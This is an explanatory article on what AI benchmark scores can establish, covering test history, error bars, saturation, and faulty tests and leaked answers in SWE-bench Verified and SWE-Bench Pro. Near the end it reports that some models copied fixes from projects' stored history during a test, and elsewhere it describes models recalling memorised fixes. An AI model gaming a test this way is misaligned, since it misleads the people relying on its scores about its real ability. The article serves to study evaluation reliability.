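# Benchmarking AI models whose inner workings are not understood: what the results can and cannot establish

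## What is a benchmark, and why are today's models called black boxes?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers compare AI models by giving each one the same tasks. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that held a levelling rod steady so that surveyors could measure heights from a known point, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Benchmark scores now matter beyond research. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that chief executives tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks also help to determine which general-purpose models count as carrying "systemic risk".

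People rely on benchmark scores partly because they have little other evidence about how a model will behave. Most of these models are large language models, networks of billions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the network predicts text well. Nobody can tell from reading the weights how the model arrives at an answer. So when someone claims that a model can reason or is safe to release, the evidence is very often a score. How well a score supports such a claim depends first on how the score is produced.

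### From one task to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a typical coding task. The model must fix a security hole that lets users get past a program's login by leaving the password field empty. One such task is called an item.

A language model only produces text. Other software, called the harness, sends it the prompt, carries out the commands it writes, such as opening a file or running a program, returns the results, and stops it when it reaches its limit on time or text. (Anthropic separates the part that lets the model act from the part that runs the whole test and records the results; "harness" here covers both.) The same model may do much better with good tools and a generous time limit, so every score reflects both the model and the harness.

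When the model stops, a grader marks the result. In Anthropic's example, the grader relies mainly on two small test programs. One tries to log in with an empty password, the other with no password at all, and the repaired program must reject both attempts. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that draws on real bug reports from popular Python projects, also uses tests. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. For other kinds of item, the grader may be an answer key, a person, or a second model with a marking guide. A good grader checks the outcome itself and ignores the model's account of it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

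The last step is an average. Write xᵢ = 1 if the model passes item i and xᵢ = 0 if it fails. With n items,

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

If a model solves 400 of the 500 repair tasks in a benchmark, its score is 80%. The score does not record which 100 tasks the model failed, and a second model could also score 80% while failing a quite different set of tasks. It also does not show whether the first model would solve the same 400 tasks on another run, since the output of these models varies from run to run.

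*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a study in the philosophy of science, adds one more component, the public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The leaderboard plays no part in calculating the scores, but it is the reason developers try so hard to raise them.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People mean two different things when they call these models black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Either can occur without the other. Rudin's example of a secret but probably simple model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Outsiders cannot see its formula and may not be able to run it on their own cases, yet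 Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts just as well. A large language model with published weights is the opposite case, because anyone can download and inspect it but no one can explain what they find.

It helps to have separate words. An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. White-box access means that the evaluator can also inspect and alter the weights and the model's internal activity. Opacity is the lack of a usable explanation of how the model computes its answers, even for someone who holds the weights. (Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, counts technical illiteracy as a further form of opacity, but that is no obstacle to the engineers who build these systems.)

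An outsider with black-box access usually does not know what text the company trained the model on, and so cannot check whether it included the test questions. The outsider also cannot examine the internal activity behind a suspicious answer, and may not be able to tell whether the company has changed the model since last month. The developer does not face these limits, and a contract or a law could remove all of them for outsiders.

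Even an engineer at the company, who can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication that led to an answer, can still be unable to say why the model gave that answer or what it would do with a slightly different question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman telling a summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain models from their internals. By September 2026, every leading developer had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

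Most people outside those companies face both problems at once. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of mostly social scientists, starts from this combination and proposes studying AI the way economists and psychologists study people, by observing what it does in well-chosen situations. Those disciplines have learned a lot about human behaviour with only a limited understanding of how brains produce it.

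### Why so much rests on tests

Engineers can usually check what they build by means other than testing. A programmer who wants to know what a payroll program does with a negative salary can find the line of source code that handles it. If there is a specification, a document that states what the program must do, the programmer can compare the code with it and, for small critical programs, even prove that the two agree. Programmers still test their work, and nobody reads the whole of a very large program. But when a test fails, they can normally trace the failure to particular lines and work out which other inputs will cause the same problem. For a bridge, engineers can use theory to calculate the load at which it will fail from the strength of the steel and the dimensions of the beams, even if nobody will ever put that load on it.

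Neither check is possible for a trained network. Its source code is short, and it multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way whatever the question. The difference between a model that speaks good French and one that doesn't lies in the weights, and no single weight stands for French. There is no full specification either, because people turned to training when they could not write down the rules for recognising a dog or repairing an arbitrary bug. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes a trade-off in which developers have little influence over how the system solves its problem. This lets the system find subtle solutions that older methods would probably miss, but it also makes the system opaque.

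The closest thing AI has to a theory of materials is the scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's average error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Scaling laws are useful for planning a training run, but they can't be used to predict whether the model can fix a particular security flaw.

Rudin would object that opacity is often a choice. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or credit histories, simple models that a person can read tend to do about as well as complicated ones, and Rudin argues that people should use them for high-stakes decisions. That seems right for courts and banks. But nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or repair software, so anyone who wants those things has to use an opaque model and test it.

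### How scored tests took over

The basic method is to train a system on one part of the data and score it on the rest, which it has not seen, so that memorising the examples does not raise its score. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in 1959, in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers.

Benchmarking caught on in the late 1980s, largely because funders wanted to see whether they were getting anything for their money. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for many AI projects that achieved little of what they promised, and by the mid-1980s funders were wary. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes how the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne overcame this by funding speech recognition research and grading it by performance on shared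 datasets, which a government standards institute would maintain. The researchers at first objected to two tests a year, but eventually tested themselves every hour.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) specified two sets of 100 recorded sentences. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none, and sentences that a system could not parse stayed in the total. The rules forbade developers to tune their systems on the test sentences, but allowed many exceptions, such as comparing algorithms or grammars. Pallett conceded that such heavy use "constitutes training on test material" and would limit how useful the sentences would be afterwards.

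Accounts differ on how the programme affected the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the 1987 benchmark helped bring on an AI winter, because the most advanced systems could not beat plain statistical methods. Barocas and colleagues write that the winter had already begun, and that many people credit Wayne's programme with starting a period of fast progress in speech recognition. Their account fits the dates better, since Wayne designed the programme in response to the shortage of funds.

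ImageNet, the benchmark that launched the current era of AI, tests whether a system can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points, and neural networks soon took over the field. Reported error rates on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In statistical theory, test data should be kept locked away, because a test loses its value once people have adjusted their systems to it. Machine-learning researchers put the data on the internet and competed on it for years. The resulting systems were still useful beyond ImageNet, although the theory gave reason to expect otherwise. Hardt's explanation is that the useful product was the ranking. A model that beat another on ImageNet usually beat it on other image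 collections too, even though the accuracy of both could change a great deal from one collection to the next. Hardt is less confident about language models. They train on huge scrapes of the internet, and nobody running a test knows how much each one has in effect practised for it, so a worse model may score higher because it had more practice.

### Six things people conclude from a score

A ranking is a modest thing to get out of a test. People now want a good deal more. Take again the model that solved 400 of 500 repair tasks. Someone might draw any of these conclusions, from the least ambitious to the most:

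1. The model solved these 400 tasks. Even this can be false, if the grader passed bad repairs or the model had seen the answers.
2. It would solve about 80% of similar tasks that nobody has tried on it yet.
3. It has the ability that the benchmark is named after, such as "software engineering" or "reasoning". This needs construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability in its name.
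4. It works in a certain way. It finds the cause of a fault and reasons its way to a repair, say, and does not just recall a similar repair from its training data.
5. It will perform in use, on a company's own untidy code, with staff who describe their bugs badly.
6. It lacks a dangerous ability, or is safe. Suppose the 100 failures include every task that called for breaking into another computer. Someone may conclude that the model cannot do it. This argument runs from failure to absence, so a low score now has to carry the weight.

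Freiesleben and Zezulka write such arguments in the general form M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. The measurement is 400 out of 500 each time, and only the assumptions increase. For the conclusion about similar tasks, they list three assumptions that are sufficient together. The model must be independent of the test items, the items must be independent random draws from one population of tasks, and there must be enough items. Conclusions about a named ability need further assumptions, for example that the tasks capture what matters about the ability, and decisions about use need still more. If one assumption fails, the conclusion may fail too, however good the evidence for the others.

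The six do not build strictly on one another. Someone can have good grounds to expect a model to perform well in use without knowing how it works, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood what it did in the body. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful. In their view, whether good test results carry over to real use depends on whether the model has learned the right mechanism, and tests of its outputs cannot identify that mechanism.

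## How precise is a benchmark score?

The model that solved 400 of 500 repair tasks would probably not score exactly 80% on another 500, because some would be easier for it and others harder. The score is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result, so it needs a margin of error.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the usual statistics to language models. Picture a huge population of possible tasks from which the benchmark's builders drew n at random, and let p be the share of those n that the model passes. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the model's success rate on the whole population:

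SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 400 out of 500, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is 80%, give or take 3.5 points. If we repeated the benchmark many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

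### Comparing two models

Call this model A, and suppose that model B solves 410 of the same tasks, or 82%. If we have only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), about 2.5 points. B's lead of 2 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be luck.

But this calculation treats A and B as if they had taken different tests. They took the same one, and if they mostly fail on the same hard tasks, a hard batch lowers both scores and the effect cancels out. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models task by task. Suppose both solve 390 tasks and both fail 80. They disagree on the other 30, of which B alone solves 20 and A alone solves 10. Count +1 for each task that only B solves, −1 for each that only A solves, and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.02, which is B's lead, and its standard error is

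√((30/500 − 0.02²)/500) ≈ 0.011.

The standard error has fallen from 2.5 points to 1.1 without any extra tasks being run. B's lead is now 1.8 standard errors, still just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. A fair coin tossed 30 times splits 20 to 10 or more unevenly about one time in ten. The comparison requires both models' results on every task, which developers often don't publish.

Miller also calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points between two models 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how much the models agree. HumanEval, a well-known coding benchmark, has 164 questions.

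### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The questions in a benchmark often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. Miller's correction adds a term for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. When a model tends to pass or fail a whole group together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows. It tripled on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Models may well tend to pass or fail repair tasks from the same software project together too, in which case 3.5 points is too small a margin for model A.

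Small benchmarks have a different problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of test results from models whose true accuracy they had set themselves, and counted how often the usual interval contained it. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. And if a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

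(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a score of 20 out of 20, this interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 400 out of 500, it runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as before. The choice of method therefore matters much more for expensive specialist benchmarks, which may have only a few dozen items, than for large ones.

Picking the winner also inflates its score. Suppose 20 models all have a true success rate of 80%, and each takes its own 500-task test. The best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average, just by luck. (The effect is smaller if they all take the same test, since they then share some of the luck.) The same happens when a developer runs one model at several settings and reports the best result. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI notes that the model's scores "are the maximum at any effort", where effort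 is how much work the model puts into an answer. More effort usually helps, so most of the best setting's lead may be real, but a fresh run at that setting should score a little lower on average.

### Running the same test again

So far the uncertainty has come from the choice of tasks. The models' answers also vary from run to run. Epoch AI, a research group, twice tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same score both times, six problems out of 48. But the model solved eight different problems in all, so only four of the six were the same. (One run used the ChatGPT website and the other Epoch's own harness, so chance may not explain the whole difference.)

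Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / n.

Running every task K times and averaging the results divides the variance within a task by K but does not change the variance between tasks, so ten runs of 500 tasks give a less precise score than one run of 5,000 tasks. If the model's pass rates on the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

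Whether to add runs or tasks depends on which contributes more to the score's uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Each model was fairly consistent from run to run on the penguin questions, which differed more in difficulty. The models were more erratic on the logic questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic test, and extra questions more with the penguin test.

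Some testers try to remove the randomness by turning down the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how freely it departs from its most likely next word. Miller advises against this. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time would then get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. This changes the model's behaviour and turns variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeating the test can't reduce.

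Most leading models run on their developers' servers, which adds variation that no formula accounts for. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in its research environment or through its interface for programmers, and warns that the ChatGPT product may answer slightly differently because its instructions and tools differ. The company may also update a model without changing its name. *AI Behavioral Science* lists "a subject that changes between tests" among the difficulties of studying these systems. If a model's score falls 3 points between March and June, the cause could be chance or a change to the model.

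Computing equipment can affect a score too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) limits each calculation the model runs in Python to 30 seconds, so a program that finishes on a fast machine may time out on a slow one.

The choice of harness can affect a score more than all of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models must find their way through unfamiliar interactive environments. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Both results are genuine, but they are 37 points apart, about ten times the margin of error on model A's score. OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real use better and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark, which may be true.

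### Similar to what?

The standard error also depends on the assumption that the items are a random sample from a defined population. Benchmark builders almost never draw such a sample. The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from popular Python projects, and its builders could use only bugs for which tests existed. The margin of 3.5 points therefore estimates how much the score would move if the same people built another benchmark in the same way. It leaves out any difference between their tasks and the ones a reader cares about, such as faults in a bank's old payment system.

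NIST distinguishes two quantities that a benchmark score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, so the usual error bar, which also reflects the sampling of questions, is too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak. NIST also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, and the wider population of questions still has to be defined separately.

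In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate the test for ImageNet, a photograph-sorting benchmark. They took photographs from the original source, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Their new set had 10,000 images, enough for a margin of error of about one point, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models they tested. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

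### Can people wear out a test set?

An obvious explanation was that researchers had used the old images too often. By 2019 they had been adjusting their systems to raise their ImageNet scores for almost a decade, and statistical theory gives good reason to worry about this.

Someone who can repeatedly submit answers to a test and see the scores can inflate their result, even if the correct answers stay hidden. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. Most will score slightly above or below 50%. The guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, but would score 50% on new questions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman et al., 2019) gives the general rule. After k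 attempts on n yes-or-no questions, where each attempt can use the earlier scores, the worst-case inflation is of order √(k/n). If all k systems are fixed before any scores are seen, the inflation grows far more slowly, like √((log k)/n).

Recht and colleagues could use the replication to test this explanation. Newer systems lost slightly less on the fresh images than older ones did. If the explanation were right, they should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more years of adjustment. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the systems barely changed.

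Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found much the same in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), which covered 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants there see their score on one part of the test data, while the organisers keep another part back for the final ranking. Even with tens of thousands of entries, the gap between the two scores was typically under one point. Among the exceptions, one competition had only 90 public test items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, which made the effective sample very small.

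It is less clear why the worst case didn't happen. Part of the reason may be that competitors were trying to build good systems, and nobody was attacking the test the way the guesser above did. Feldman and Hardt also prove that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers instead of two, and ImageNet has 1,000.

Something else must therefore have caused the 11-point drop, and Recht and colleagues thought that their new images were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained how this could have happened. Recht's team had matched old and new images by the share of workers who agreed that the picture fitted its label, but only about ten workers judged each image, so the share was a noisy measure. The old images had already passed a strict selection, while the new candidates came from a pool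 with many poor ones, so a new image was more likely to have a high share by luck. When Engstrom's team showed each image to 40 workers, agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

So a careful team trying to copy a benchmark changed its difficulty by several times the margin of error without noticing. The ranking stayed the same, as Hardt's account would suggest. Rankings of language models have another weakness besides unequal practice, because many benchmarks combine scores from very different tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that adding weak models to some popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the strongest ones.

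### When models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark can also become uninformative because models get too good at it. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two figures come from slightly different tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. The following month, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the revision of the whole benchmark raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The revision can't explain the rise on Tier 4, though, because a perfect model could have scored about 60% on the old version even if all 19 faulty problems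 had been impossible to get right.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five that Epoch withheld, so access does not account for that model's results.

On a benchmark this small, a large gap in scores can mean little. The published percentages fit a revised set of 41 problems, with Astra solving 40 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solving 36, or 87.8%. Astra's lead of almost ten points could come from only four problems. If each of those four were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

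Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are close to its ceiling and their scores are too close together to tell apart. To measure this they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divide it by its standard error to get R, and compute

S = exp(−R²).

S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an S of 0.7 or more, the study's threshold for high saturation.

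That count depends heavily on the decision by Akhtar and colleagues to replace the number of items in each benchmark with its square root, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. A test with 500 items then counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scored 82% and the fifth 80% on our 500 repair tasks, S would be 0.97, which is very high. With the true number of items, it would be 0.52, which is moderate. When the researchers used the true numbers, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

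By this measure, Tier 4 was not saturated in September, because the five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 73.2% and 97.6%. Scores could still distinguish Astra from the weakest of these models, but they had almost no room to show that another model was better than Astra.

Larger test sets tended to be less saturated, as the standard error formula would suggest. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Saturation can also be a good sign, since it may mean that models have mastered the task.

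The most surprising claim from Akhtar and colleagues is that keeping test items secret does not, alone, prevent saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose items are secret, but only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect one of those four to be saturated instead of two, and we couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. Builders also keep items secret mainly to stop models from learning the answers in advance, rather than to slow saturation. A model that has become good at the task without seeing the answers will reach the top of a private test too.

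## Could the score come from faulty marking or leaked answers?

A margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for wrong marks, which adding more tasks or runs does not correct. The score comes out too low if the grader fails a good repair, and too high if the model saw the answer during training, which researchers call contamination. Both problems affected SWE-bench, the collection of coding tasks that SWE-bench Verified draws from, and each made the other worse.

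### How the coding tasks got their hidden tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to provide realistic programming tasks that a computer could mark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after the fix and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

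In each task the model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The method needs very little human labour, but it relies on tests that people wrote for another purpose. A programmer who adds a test to a pull request is checking one fix, and the test may depend on details that came up only in discussion of that fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning, in the maintainers' exact words, that the setting is being phased out, but the user's report doesn't mention this warning.

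To weed out tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 tasks drawn at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the problem report left out and on how likely the tests were to fail a valid repair. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 on either scale from even one developer. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Together with a few other faults, these problems ruled out 68.3%. From the roughly 540 tasks left, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

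GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they should if the developers had mostly removed impossible tasks.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

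In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail that a correct repair does not need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it takes account of type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task. If a model writes a working repair but gives the function another name, the tests crash before they check anything.

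In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task had not asked for. In one such task, from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three separate faults in one function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the fault described but still failed the tests. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Of the 138 tasks, 82 were flawed, which is 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was within three points of that, so a model that had not seen leaked answers might have stopped improving near 83.6%, however good it became at repairing software.

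However, 84% is not a firm limit. The engineers called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, and a model could guess the name `get_annotation`. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cites the group's earlier, lower estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the limit between 90% and 95%, though the page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI did not re-examine the other 362 tasks. o3 could apparently pass them reliably, so their tests can't be impossible, but some may accept bad repairs.

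### Models that remembered the fixes

OpenAI had also noticed that its newer model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. One of the 31 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for this task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model noted that `edit_only` was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django. The task is set before the parameter existed, so a model or human programmer who remembers it from later versions already knows part of the answer.

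To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized, and could change its approach after each turn. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each reply contained. In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its prompts, and people read the examples that OpenAI published.

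All three models had memorized some code. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task description. It named the method that the fix had changed and reproduced the new condition exactly, including a password check that the fragment did not mention. Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line numbers from only its task's ID. Claude reproduced, word for word, a comment and the code beneath it from the astronomy library Astropy.

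The Claude example does not show that the model had seen the fix, though it had clearly seen Astropy's source code. The lines it reproduced are ones the fix deletes, so they belong to the old code, which a model attempting the task is given anyway. OpenAI also published examples without an overall rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 500 fixes these models could reproduce.

### Why a leak helps most on a faulty task

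Having seen a fix can help a model most on tasks it would otherwise usually fail. A strong model that would pass a fair task 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points. On the pylint task, a model will nearly always fail unless it knows the name `get_annotation`, so remembering the name gives it a good chance of passing. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had the information that the task left out.

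Faulty tasks can therefore give a higher score to a model that is worse at repairing software. Suppose one model solves all 418 fair tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones, for 83.6%. Another solves only 380 of the fair tasks but has memorized enough to pass 50 of the flawed ones, for 430 in total, or 86%. The problem grows as models improve, because when they all solve nearly every fair task, the flawed ones account for most of the difference between their scores.

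Scores did go past 84%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had made available only to selected partners. At that score, the model passed about 470 tasks. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, it passed at least 51 of them.

Anthropic had checked for memorisation by estimating how likely each repair was to be memorised and leaving out the suspicious tasks. Its reference setting removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark in the SWE-bench family. The model's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, shrank by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement. On SWE-bench Verified that lead was 13 points, so most of it seems real. But the check is less reassuring about the score itself. On tasks like the pylint one, the model needs to remember only a function name, and a filter that looks for copied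 code could easily miss that.

OpenAI's engineers may also have been too strict, and a good enough model may be able to work out the unstated names from a project's conventions. Anyone with the list of 82 tasks could check how different models did on them, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without the label for each task.

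### The replacement had the same problems

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark made in much the same way from other projects. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark, analysed with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. For example, one task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

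Another task in that audit has tests that only an incorrect fix can pass. The benchmark copied them from a version of a project called flipt in which a bug made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is "true", but the test passes only if the code returns "false".

OpenAI reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then had them reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes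 one task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. At least 105 of the passes were therefore on broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count.

The model could have passed some of these 105 tasks without having seen the answers, because "broken" here includes tasks whose tests are lenient enough to pass a half-finished repair. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of them, another 36 passes came from tasks with a different main fault, such as an over-strict test or a misleading description. Memory or good guessing could explain those passes. According to The Decoder, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already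 dropped the benchmark in June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' stored history during the test.

In February, OpenAI also ran its 15-turn probe on SWE-Bench Pro. It found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model could reproduce a whole fix. So bad tests were probably a larger problem than contamination on this benchmark.

### Wrong answer keys

A multiple-choice test has no hidden requirements, since the grader only compares the model's choice with an answer key. But the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released on December 1. They gave 5,406 of MMLU's questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one.

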